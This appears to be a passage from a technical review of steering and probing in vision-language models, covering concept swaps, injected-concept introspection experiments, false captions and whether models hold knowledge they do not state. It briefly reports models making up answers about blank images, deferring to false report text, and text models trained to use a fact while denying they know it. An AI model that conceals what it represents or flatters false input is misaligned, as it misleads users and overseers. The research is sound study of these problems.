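Here v is the direction for A and w the direction for B, both of length 1. In the running example, h = (3, 1, 2) has a reading of 2.6 for "dog". Suppose the direction for "horse" is w = (0, 0, 1). Removing the dog component gives (1.44, −1.08, 2), and adding 2.6w gives (1.44, −1.08, 4.6). The dog reading is now 0, and the horse reading has risen from 2 to 4.6.

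The swap doesn't need a steering strength, because the amount of A present sets the size of the edit. Tokens with a dog reading near zero hardly change, so the same formula can be applied to every image token. But if the two directions overlap, some of A remains. With the earlier "cat" direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose cosine with v is 0.48, the dog reading after the swap would be 2.6 × 0.48, or about 1.25.

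Savietto and colleagues made the edit at the output of the projector, just before the image tokens enter the language model. They took directions for six colours from computer-generated images of coloured shapes and tested them on 60 photographs, swapping each colour for each of the other five. They also tried combinations such as "red square" in generated scenes, and plain shapes in photographs. The table shows how often the swap succeeded with directions from average hidden states and from probes.

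| Test | Directions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in photographs | Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colours in photographs | Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Coloured shapes in generated scenes | Averages | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Coloured shapes in generated scenes | Probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Shapes in photographs | Averages | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |
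| Shapes in photographs | Probes | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

The probes detected colours almost perfectly, but their directions hardly worked for swapping colours in two of the three models. Keeping only the main directions along which the probes differed helped. In InternVL, this gave the best results in all three tests, at 92.0%, 46.8% and 22.0%.

The test with coloured shapes is the strictest. After a swap from a red square to a blue triangle, the model had to say that the triangle was present and the square absent, and still answer correctly about a third object. It did so in three quarters of cases. General damage to the model is very unlikely to produce this pattern so often, although the study did not test random directions as a control.

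How often the swap worked with plain shapes depended on the original shape. In Qwen, it worked in 86% of cases for stars but only 1% for squares. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a drawn square looks too unlike the square objects in photographs, whereas a colour looks much the same in drawings and photographs.

### Overlapping directions and visual errors

VLMs sometimes combine the features of different objects. For example, a model asked whether an image contains a purple heart may say yes when the image contains a purple star and a blue heart. These errors occur without any steering. Savietto and colleagues tested whether they are more common when the directions for the objects overlap.

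They generated images with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked the models whether a particular one was present. They grouped the images by the highest cosine between the requested object's direction and that of any other object in the scene. As this cosine rose, the models more often overlooked objects that were present (its correlation with accuracy was −0.90 to −0.97) and more often reported objects that were absent (−0.69 to −0.88).

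These correlations are between group averages, so they are stronger than correlations between single images would be. The cosine depends mostly on whether two objects share a colour or a shape, and shared features could make the search harder for a reason other than overlap. To show that overlap causes the errors, an experiment would have to change the overlap while keeping the image the same.

A second task separates the two explanations a little better because it uses continuous shades. The model had to pick which of 4 to 12 labelled squares was closest in colour to a target. Its confidence was the score of the chosen label minus the average score of the others. The cosines between colour directions correlated with confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the colour wheel. But the two measures predicted the model's choice about equally well, with roughly 70%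 accuracy.

### Marking an object as the one in question

A model can also give a different answer because it applies the question to a different object. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found a direction that marks an object as the one being asked about. They placed the question before the image so that the question could affect the representations of the image tokens.

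To find the direction, researchers ran the same image once with each of two questions, such as how many shapes are red and how many are blue. For a red heart, they subtracted its hidden states under the second question from those under the first, then averaged these differences over many images. The object's colour and shape cancel because the image is the same in both runs, leaving the referent vector.

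In one example, the image contained a single green shape and a blue cross. Adding the referent vector to the tokens of the cross made Qwen2.5-VL-7B count two green shapes. Subtracting the vector from the only matching object can reduce the count to zero or turn a "yes" into a "no". For questions about position, subtracting it from the correct object and adding it to another made the model name the other object. Among questions that the model had answered correctly before the edits, the edits changed about 60% of counts and nearly all answers to yes-or-no and position questions. Each edit covered a block of 15 layers.

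A random vector of the same size did worse in every task. However, damaging an object's tokens can be enough to change "one" to "none" or "yes" to "no", and strong random vectors did this. Song and colleagues therefore tested the referent vector only at strengths below the point where random vectors began to change answers this way.

Vectors from one task usually worked on the others, but those from position questions transferred poorly to counting. The vectors also worked on 100 COCO photographs, although the researchers had extracted them from drawings of simple shapes. A vector therefore seems to represent that something is being asked about, whatever the object or question.

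The question changed the readings of ordinary concepts too. A request to focus on shape raised the reading for each object's shape, and asking what was to the left of a square raised the colour and shape readings for the object there, mainly in late layers. When Song and colleagues froze that object's tokens to prevent further changes, the model favoured the correct answer less strongly. In models that process the question first, a detector's threshold may therefore need to change with the question.

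### Does a swapped concept carry into further reasoning?

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, tested whether a swapped concept takes part in later reasoning. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B the Canadian flag and asked for either the country or its capital. An edit that only replaces the word "Canada" with "Australia" at the end should not affect the answer about the capital.

Like Decoder-as-a-Probe, their method uses an averaged Jacobian to give every word in the vocabulary a direction in the hidden states. The first edit swapped the hidden states' components along the "Canada" and "Australia" directions. The model then named the country as Australia but still gave the capital as Ottawa.

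The second edit used up to 25 words per country, chosen because their directions together best reconstruct what distinguishes the flag's hidden state from those of other flags. For Canada, these include "Canadian" and "maple". The edit also needs a second run of the model, with the Australian flag and the same question:

h′ = h(Canada) − Ph(Canada) + Ph(Australia)

The matrix P keeps only the part of a hidden state that lies in the space spanned by the directions chosen for the two countries. After this edit, the model answered "Australia" to the first question and "Canberra" to the second.

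Huang and Wang repeated the test with 50 pairs of flags. Using five words per country, chosen by reconstruction, redirected nearly every answer about the capital. Using about eight forms of the country's name, including translations and word fragments, redirected fewer than half. The direction for a country's name is therefore enough to change which country the model names, but it misses much of what the model uses to find the capital.

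The broader edit also changed the model's answers about some other facts. Replacing Ireland with Tunisia changed the capital to Tunis and the currency code to TND, but the model did not give Tunisia's calling code or internet domain. Results were mixed on questions that required a further step. Replacing Canada with Greece correctly changed the region containing the capital from Ontario to Attica, but replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the code of the capital's airport from CPH to SIN instead of KIN.

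A weakness of this design is that the second run is already working out the Australian capital, so the edit may copy some of the answer. Huang and Wang reduced this risk by excluding the words of the answer when they chose directions, but directions for other words can overlap with those for the answer. In the main tests they also edited every layer of the language model. Edits limited to a few consecutive layers had little effect early in the network and worked mainly in later layers, where the answer may already be forming.

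Another test checked whether the model needs these components. The researchers replaced the flag with a grey image and kept the cases in which the model could no longer name the capital. Restoring the country components along 35 directions recovered about 85% of the answers. But when the researchers removed the same components from the run with the flag, the model still gave most of the answers. Only 15% of cases passed both tests, meaning that restoring the components recovered the answer and removing them eliminated it. Adding a concept is therefore often enough to produce an answer even when the model can reach that answer without it, which suggests that the model has other ways to get there.

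### Can a model recognise an injected concept?

In a concept injection experiment, researchers add a concept direction to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it notices anything. They know what they added, so they can check the answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, note that in earlier text-only work, the strongest Claude models noticed and correctly named about one in five injected concepts and almost never reported an injection when there was none. Their paper extends the method to VLMs, which must also distinguish an injected concept from the contents of the image. Psychologists call the corresponding human ability reality monitoring.

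The prompt explains that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into the network, that some trials have no injection, and that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model must then name the main object it sees, say whether there was an injection, and name the injected thought. In the basic test, the image is plain grey.

To find a direction, the researchers ask the model to tell them about a concept and record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They subtract the average hidden state for 50 unrelated words and scale the result to length 1. They then multiply this direction by the length of the hidden state they are changing and by a strength α, and add it to that state.

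This edit applies to the tokens that open the answer and to every token the model generates, so the concept is absent while the model processes the image and the question.

The experiment used 150 concepts, such as "pizza" and "lighthouse". Fifty of them were used to choose the best layer and strength for each model. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection, named the right concept and did not also report the concept as visible. Gemma-3-27B succeeded in 34.7% of trials at layer 37 of 62 with strength α = 0.2, and in 33.0% of trials on the 100 concepts not used to choose these settings.

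The controls test several simpler explanations:

- **False alarms.** Without an injection, Gemma reported one in only 3 of 972 trials, or 0.3%.
- **General disturbance.** It never reported an injection when the researchers added a random direction of the same size.
- **A bias towards "yes".** The injections never made it answer "yes" to 100 unrelated factual questions whose correct answer was "no".
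- **Ordinary steering.** A different prompt did not mention injected thoughts and asked for the first word that came to mind. With the same injection, Gemma gave the exact concept word in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when the prompt asked about thoughts.

The last control matters most because if the injection merely made a word more likely, the word should also have appeared often when the model could choose any word. The table compares six models on the grey image. The two naming columns count only exact matches, and the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B come from 50 concepts.

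| Model | Reports an injection | Reports one for a random direction | Names the concept as a thought | Gives it as the first word | Reports it as visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
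| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | not available | 48.7% |

Only Gemma named the concept more often as a thought than as a first word. Qwen3-VL-8B reported most injections but rarely named the injected concept, so it seems to detect a change without identifying it. LLaVA did not follow the format of the first-word prompt. The comparison does not show whether larger models are better at the task, because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more parameters than Gemma but uses only 3 billion of them for each token.

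### Confusing the injected with the visible

Gemma's success depended on the image being blank. When the image showed an unrelated object, the success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, and the share of trials in which Gemma reported any injection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. Gemma still usually named the visible object. With real photographs, the success rate was 1.9%, compared with 41.7% for the same concepts on a grey image.

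LLaVA changed in the other direction, rising from 6.7% to 16.0%. On a grey image, it often named the injected concept as the object in the image. A real object may help because the model names that object instead.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also found that stronger injections were more likely to be mistaken for part of the image. On the grey image, Gemma reported the concept as visible in no trials at α = 0.1, in 22.7% at 0.2 and in 51% at 0.4.

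Small changes to the prompt had effects of similar size. Removing the sentence that distinguishes thoughts from the image lowered the success rate to 10.0%, and Gemma reported the concept as visible in 65% of trials. When the question about the injection came before the one about the visible object, the success rate was zero. With another wording and no injection, Gemma still reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures of objects, such as "temptation" for an apple. The 34.7% therefore depends on a favourable prompt and is not a stable measure of what Gemma can recognise.

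It is also hard to guarantee that a model will keep track of sources when all the information comes from its input. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) gave 11 VLMs an image with a caption for a different scene and asked what one of the two contained. The best models almost always used the right source. They then trained pairs of vectors to make a model confuse the two sources. Adding these vectors in the early or middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B could make it answer almost entirely from the wrong source, especially when they were added to the tokens that mark the image and the caption.

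### What layer and token position decide

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues next injected concepts at Gemma's 256 image tokens. When they used directions from text, the model did not report the concept at any layer or strength, either as visible or as a thought. Strong injections made it report some injected thought in about half of trials, but random directions had the same effect.

The researchers therefore made a visual direction for each concept by averaging the image tokens of a generated picture of it and subtracting the average over the pictures of all 150 concepts. The table shows selected results on the grey image.

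| Place of the injection | Direction | α | Concept reported as visible | Injection reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, layer 26 | Visual | 1.0 | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| Image tokens, projector output | Visual | 0.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Image tokens, layer 5 | Visual | 0.4 | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | Visual | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | Random | 0.8 | 0.0% | 46.0% |
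| Answer tokens, layer 37 | Text | 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% |

Writing a random direction at the image tokens can lead Gemma to output a report of a disturbance. But when the direction represents a recognisable object, Gemma's output describes the object as part of the image. The rows differ in direction, layer and strength as well as position, so position alone may not explain every difference between them.

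Writing visual directions at image tokens worked from layer 5 to layer 21 but not at layers 29 or 37. To find out why, the researchers used trials with a visible object and a concept injected at the answer tokens. From a chosen layer onward, they replaced the hidden states of the image tokens with those from a grey image. When the replacement began at layer 5 or 15, Gemma correctly named the injected thought in about 33% of trials, almost as often as with a real grey image. When it began at layer 25 or later, the rate was at most 2.7%, and Gemma usually reported the injected concept as visible. The information that interferes with the report therefore passes from the image tokens to the text tokens between layers 15 and 25, so later edits to the image tokens have little effect on the answer.

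The same timing may explain why text directions failed. The text direction most similar to each visual direction belonged to the same concept in only 4% of cases at layer 13, but in 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53. The visual and text directions for a concept thus become similar mostly after the image tokens have lost their influence. Wybitul and colleagues found earlier alignment in the smaller Gemma 3 4B, but they tested it by adjusting images to match text vectors, not by comparing the directions of ordinary pictures with those of words. A text vector for "red" worked at the image tokens of PaliGemma 2, but text vectors evidently do not work there for every model and concept.

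The failure at the projector output is harder to explain, because Savietto and colleagues swapped colours there in Gemma 3 12B with 95.7% success. Changing an existing object's colour may be easier than creating an object in a grey image, and the swap also removes the original colour. The two studies used different model sizes and strengths too, so they don't show which difference matters.

### From injected concepts to false captions

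In their last main experiment, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested ordinary image descriptions, with no mention of thoughts. They used 108 COCO photographs and injected a concept absent from the photograph's labels. They then asked Gemma-3-27B either to caption the image in one sentence or to say whether the object was in it.

The model never mentioned the absent object in its captions when nothing was injected, or when the injected direction was random or represented an unrelated concept. Injecting a text direction for the object at the answer tokens made the model mention it in 5% of captions at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4. Injecting a visual direction at the image tokens in layer 21 made the model mention it in 87% of captions at α = 0.2. In one case, the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

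The share of "yes" answers when asked about the absent object rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and injecting an unrelated concept or a random direction raised it by a similar amount. A benchmark such as POPE, which relies on yes-or-no questions like this one, would therefore miss most of the effect.

Steering can change yes-or-no answers, as both the concept swap and the referent vector did reliably. Those edits act mainly on the tokens of particular objects, whereas the injection adds the concept to every image token. This may suggest a subject for the whole picture without placing an object anywhere in it, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

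The captions show that writing a concept into the image tokens is enough to cause a false description, but not that ordinary hallucinations begin this way. The injected vector is a fifth as long as the hidden state and appears at all 256 image tokens, and nothing in the study suggests that an unedited model produces such a pattern. The logit-lens results of Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does, since hallucinated objects usually had a lower probability at the image tokens than real ones. The weaker effect at the answer tokens may more closely resemble hallucinations that arise from the text.

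Concept directions can become active without an injection. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues told Gemma either to imagine an object or not to think about it while producing a fixed sentence about an image. In the later layers, the reading for the object was higher when Gemma was told to imagine it for 95% to 99% of concepts. But Gemma was not describing the image falsely in this experiment. To connect the injections with natural hallucination, researchers would need to find the same directions active in unedited runs where the model mentions an object that isn't in the image, then ablate them and see whether the object disappears from the description. They would also need to test longer captions, since these experiments stopped at 40 tokens and VLMs hallucinate more as a caption goes on.

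## Can steering bring out something a model represents but does not say?

Steering can make a model report a concept that is not in the image. It might also strengthen information that the model already represents but leaves out of its answer. The argument for this usually starts with a probe that detects a fact in the hidden states even though the model's answer ignores or contradicts it. This mismatch suggests, but does not prove, that the model has knowledge that is missing from its answer.

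In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested nine VLMs on 9,000 combinations of model and question. In 28.1% of these combinations, the model registered by their measure that the image was blank but still made up an answer, which they call visual sycophancy. The rate rose with model size in Qwen2.5-VL, from 25.5% to 40.1%, but was near zero in the newer Qwen3-VL models.

Another explanation is that the signal is too weak or incomplete to support an answer. A probe can pick up any information that predicts its labels, even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. It can also succeed when the model represents only part of the answer. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), probes could partly tell which components belonged to a solution, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73, but could barely predict whether the model's complete answer would be valid (0.52 to 0.61).

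Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give "knowing" a testable definition for text models. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, score each one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

One test question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Pairing each of two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When answers were scored by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them, three pairs were ranked correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave five, and a linear probe on the hidden states gave all eight. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every score based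 on its output. Across three models, the probe's K was 40% higher on average than that of the best output score. They warn that a probe that only sorts single statements into true and false may detect uncertainty, since recognising a wrong answer does not require knowing the right one.

### A blue banana

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, a dataset in which everyday objects have an unusual colour or size. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset's 493 recoloured images to study why a VLM might call a blue banana yellow. Either the model does not represent the blue, or it does but answers from its prior, the expectation that bananas are yellow.

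In seven VLMs, linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network and about 0.99 or more halfway through. The probes were almost equally confident whether the model went on to answer correctly or not. The hidden states for the recoloured and original images also differed by about as much in failures as in successes, so weak encoding does not explain most of the errors. The researchers note that probes trained on specific attributes would better test whether the hidden states encode the colour itself or something correlated with it. For example, recolouring may leave traces in an image.

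*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests whether models represent a specific answer they do not give. It uses pairs of normal and edited images, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. The smaller of two Qwen2.5-VL models counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. The researchers trained probes to choose among the numbers from 1 to 9. In 49.8% of cases where the smaller model gave the expected number instead of the true one, at least one reliable probe at an intermediate layer gave the true number a probability above 50%. The figure was 62.5% for the larger model. The probes can identify the missing answer, but they are small nonlinear networks and there were many layers to choose from, so they do not establish a concept direction.

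Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether hidden states affect the answer by replacing the blue banana's hidden states with the yellow banana's at a chosen layer. This switched 60% to 84% of outputs from the colour in the image to the usual colour. Replacing the image tokens' states produced most of the effect, while replacing only the last token's state changed almost nothing. The model's answer therefore depends on colour information in the image tokens. But because the new states come from a yellow banana, the test cannot show whether strengthening the representation of blue would correct a wrong answer.

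Steering tests this more directly. The researchers added the difference in mean activations between 200 recoloured images and the originals to every token. They also used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen 50 features that were more active for recoloured images and weaken 50 that were more active for the originals. The table gives accuracy on 293 other images, with the numbers of errors corrected and correct answers made wrong in brackets.

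| Model | Errors before steering | No steering | Linear direction | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41 | 86.0% | 87.4% (6 corrected, 2 spoiled) | 88.1% (6 corrected, 0 spoiled) |
| InternVL2-8B | 48 | 83.6% | 87.0% (16 corrected, 6 spoiled) | 87.4% (14 corrected, 3 spoiled) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34 | 88.4% | 91.8% (11 corrected, 1 spoiled) | 90.4% (8 corrected, 2 spoiled) |

Steering corrected between 15% and 33% of the errors. These figures are the best from several layers and steering strengths, and there was no random-direction control, so they may overstate the effect. Still, one fixed direction cannot specify the right colour for every object, so much of that information must come from the image, although the direction may also favour colours that were common among the recoloured objects.

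Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, found a similar limit with a different intervention. Their images included a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model might expect a parrot. They amplified 20 attention heads that write the image's answer into the output, which corrected 12% to 33% of the cases in which the model had answered from its prior instead of the image. Most errors remained in both studies, so it is uncertain how often the model represented the correct answer and could have given it.

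### A chest X-ray with the wrong report

A VLM in a medical system may receive an X-ray with a retrieved report that does not match it. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) tested whether VLMs that don't report the conflict have still detected it. They paired 738 chest X-rays with their own reports, 257 normal X-rays with abnormal reports, and 481 abnormal X-rays with normal reports. They then asked four VLMs whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive.

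No model answered "contradicts" for a mismatched pair. Qwen2-VL answered "supports" in at least 99% of cases, and LLaVA-1.5-7B usually failed to follow the answer format. Newer and larger models can also defer to false text. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), GPT-5.1 adopted a false description of an abnormal image in 92.0% of cases.

Eldagla and colleagues then looked for a hidden contradiction in InternVL2-8B. A linear probe separated matched from mismatched pairs with an AUROC of 0.638. A medical version of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, reached 0.595. To steer the model, the researchers added the difference in means between mismatched and matched pairs at layers 25 to 31. The model did not answer "contradicts" at any steering strength. At the highest strength, "supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1% and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%.

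A forced-choice test removed the "inconclusive" option, in case the model was using it to avoid answering "contradicts". The model then answered "contradicts" for 3.0% of normal X-rays paired with abnormal reports and for none of the abnormal X-rays paired with normal reports, compared with 1.3% of correctly matched pairs. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the model represents the mismatch as uncertainty, not as a hidden answer. They recommend making models rely more on the image and express uncertainty, instead of trying to extract an answer they may not have.

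### Does the X-ray result rule out hidden knowledge?

The probe may not have detected the conflict at all. Since 257 and 481 add up to 738, each X-ray apparently occurs once with its own report and once with a wrong one. If so, 65.2% of the mismatched pairs contain a normal report, compared with 34.8% of the matched pairs. A detector that ignored the image and flagged every normal report would catch 65.2% of the mismatches and correctly pass 65.2% of the matches. Its AUROC would be

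(0.652 + 0.652)/2 = 0.652

The four models' probes scored between 0.638 and 0.654. The comparison with CLIP does not rule out this shortcut, because the CLIP score measures how well image and text match without any training on the study's labels. Eldagla and colleagues leave a text-only test to future work. The steering direction comes from the same unbalanced groups, so it may point partly towards "normal report". Adding that to the hidden states would do little to make the model answer "contradicts".

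Even if the probe detects conflicts, it separates the two groups only weakly. If the readings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.638 means their averages are only half a standard deviation apart, and the best threshold would classify about 60% of pairs correctly. A null result with such a weak direction doesn't rule out an effect with a better one.

The X-ray study also steered only from layer 25 onward, which may have been too late. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered the same model, InternVL2-8B, and improved its accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3 but by at most 0.3 at layer 26. In the X-ray study, copying the states of image tokens between matched and mismatched pairs had its largest effect at layer 20, and the effect had disappeared by layer 30.

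The choice of contrast can matter as much. Golovanevsky and colleagues showed models the same recoloured image with two questions, such as "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" The difference between the hidden states gave them a direction towards answering from the image. In Qwen2-VL, this direction switched 93.6% of the colour answers that had followed the prior, whereas the direction of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues corrected 11 of 34 errors. The two studies selected their cases differently, so these rates are not directly comparable, but they show why one unsuccessful direction is weak evidence that steering cannot work. The direction for detecting something may also differ from the direction for reporting it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found that text models have different directions for whether a mathematical problem is solvable and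 whether the model says it is.

The evidence for uncertainty is also weak. The percentages in the steering experiment are consistent with a sample of 59 pairs, in which "inconclusive" answers would have risen from 5 to 10. Steering matched pairs produced no contradictions, but the paper does not report how often it produced "inconclusive" answers, nor does it test a random direction. The increase could therefore come from disturbing the model's activations in general, rather than from the specific direction used. The entropy of the output, which directly measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, did not distinguish matched from mismatched pairs.

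The forced-choice test had little chance of revealing a contradiction, because InternVL2-8B rarely chose "inconclusive" when it had that option. It chose it for 14.8% of normal X-rays paired with abnormal reports and 2.7% of abnormal X-rays paired with normal reports. For the remaining pairs, the model already favoured "supports", so removing "inconclusive" would not change its answer.

A simpler possibility is that these general-purpose models cannot read the X-rays well enough to notice the conflict. The researchers did not check this, though they could have done so by asking the models about the X-rays without a report. They acknowledge that their direction is coarse and that their experiments on hidden states cover only one model and one medical domain. Their results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that the model is concealing an answer, but they do not show that it is uncertain.

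### How steering can manufacture an answer

A positive steering result can mislead too. Let g be the score for "contradicts" minus the score for "supports", so the model prefers "contradicts" when g is above zero. Apart from the effect of a final normalisation step, adding αv after the last layer gives

g′ = g + αv·(w(contradicts) − w(supports))

where each w is the model's vocabulary vector for that answer. The added term is the same for every input. Suppose it is 3, and g is −2.5 for a mismatched pair and −2.7 for a matched one. Steering changes these values to 0.5 and 0.3, so the model now answers "contradicts" in both cases. An experiment that tested only mismatched pairs would count this as a success.

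If g were −4 for the matched pair, steering would change the answer only for the mismatched pair. But the output scores would already separate the two pairs, so lowering the threshold on g would change the same answer without steering. An edit in an earlier layer can affect different inputs differently, because later layers process it together with the rest of the hidden state. It may bring out information that the output scores do not contain, but it can also just change the model's default answer.

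Vankadaru and DuTell observed a change in the default on NaturalBench, where each yes-or-no question comes with two photographs. The correct answer differs between the photographs, so a model's answer without an image is right for one and wrong for the other. Injecting a direction for this text-only answer into three LLaVA-family models raised accuracy by 2.9 to 13.6 points where the image contradicted the answer, but lowered it by 2.9 to 11.8 points where the image agreed. Overall accuracy fell slightly. Golovanevsky and colleagues could also steer both ways, and reversing their image direction switched 46% to 57% of colour answers from the image to the prior. Such a direction controls which source the model relies on, whether or not that source is right.

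### Telling hidden knowledge from uncertainty

The clearest sign of hidden knowledge would be a correct detail that the steering direction could not have supplied. If one fixed direction made a VLM name the finding that each report gets wrong, across many X-rays, that information would have to come from the model's processing of the image. The same direction should rarely make the model claim a contradiction when the report matches the X-ray, and random directions of equal size should not have the same effect. If the model had not resolved the conflict between image and report, steering would produce more "inconclusive" answers, or claims of contradiction about as often for matched pairs as for mismatched ones.

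Output scores provide another test. A model that always answers "supports" might still give "contradicts" a probability of 2% for mismatched pairs and 1% for matched ones. Counting answers would miss this difference, but an AUROC calculated from the output score g would detect it. Under the definition of Gekhman and colleagues, a probe would have to do better than g to show hidden knowledge. The improvement can be small. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.06 in two text models.

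A probe can also succeed by detecting how difficult or unusual an input is, which other models may represent just as well. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, therefore compare probes on a text model's own hidden states with probes on those of other models. On standard tests, the two kinds of probe predict equally well whether the text model will answer correctly. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the accuracy of GLM-4.6V-Flash under different image conditions. The partial correlation was 0.44 with the model's own hidden states and 0.35 and 0.33 with those of two other VLMs. Chance could explain this difference.

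To interpret steering's failure to reveal hidden knowledge, researchers need to test it on a model known to conceal something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained text models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Separate tasks confirmed that the models had learned the facts. Researchers could similarly train a VLM to detect mismatched reports and use that information in another task, but still answer "supports" when asked directly. If steering exposed the conflict in this model but not in an ordinary one, that would be evidence against hidden knowledge in the ordinary model. If steering failed in both, the method would be too weak to settle the question.

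## Why does a direction that detects a behaviour often fail to control it?

The direction in the chest X-ray study detected mismatched reports only weakly, so its failure to steer is not very surprising. But even directions that detect a concept almost perfectly can fail to steer. Detection needs a direction along which two groups of hidden states overlap as little as possible, while steering needs one that the later layers respond to. These directions can differ because of how the hidden states vary, or because the network does not use all the information it carries. Most of the evidence comes from text-only models, and only a few studies have tested this in VLMs.

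### The geometry of probes and steering vectors

Suppose hidden states have only two entries. On average, states with the concept are higher by 1 in both entries, so the difference in means is Δμ = (1, 1). Within each group, the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, and the two vary independently. The second entry is a much noisier sign of the concept, so a good detector gives it less weight. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best linear detector divides each difference by its variance:

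w = (1/1, 1/9) = (1, 0.11)

The difference in means is at 45 degrees to the first axis and w is at about 6 degrees, so they are about 39 degrees apart. The AUROC is 0.77 for w and 0.67 for the difference in means.

Adding Δμ moves the average state without the concept exactly to the average state with it. An edit of the same length along w adds (1.41, 0.16), which is too much in the first entry and only about a sixth of what is needed in the second. If the later layers rely mainly on the second entry, w is a poor steering vector even though it is the better detector. In thousands of dimensions with very unequal variances, w and Δμ can be almost perpendicular.

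A detector can even give weight to an entry of the activation vector that contains nothing about the concept. Suppose the first entry is the concept plus background noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise, so the best detector is (1, −1). Steering along this direction would change the second entry, which the concept never affects.

The general formula is w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the entries within each group. Multiplying w by Σ gives back the difference in means, which in the first example is (1 × 1, 9 × 1/9) = (1, 1). This fits earlier results in which probes detected hallucinated words better than the difference in means did, but the difference in means steered LLaMA-7B towards truth better than the probes' weights did.

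### Between the probe and the difference in means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between these two:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

The same λ is added to every variance, so a larger λ makes differences in noise matter less. In the first example, setting λ to 5, the average of the two variances, gives a direction 22 degrees from the difference in means. Setting it to 50 reduces the angle to 4 degrees.

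One study measured truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. Because a direction can look effective just by disturbing the model more, the study compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

Reading worked best when λ was close to the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best when λ was at least ten times the average variance. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, but for sentiment it steered about as well. In a test of ten layers per model, directions closer to the difference in means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

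The researchers also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while the transferred difference in means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps.

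### Information that later layers do not use

For a small edit, the change in an answer's score is approximately

change = α(g·v)

where g is the gradient of the score, as in the calculation for concept activation vectors. If the score depends only on the second entry, then g = (0, 1), and steering along (1, 0) does nothing, even if that direction detects the concept perfectly. If g·v is negative, steering towards the concept makes the answer less likely.

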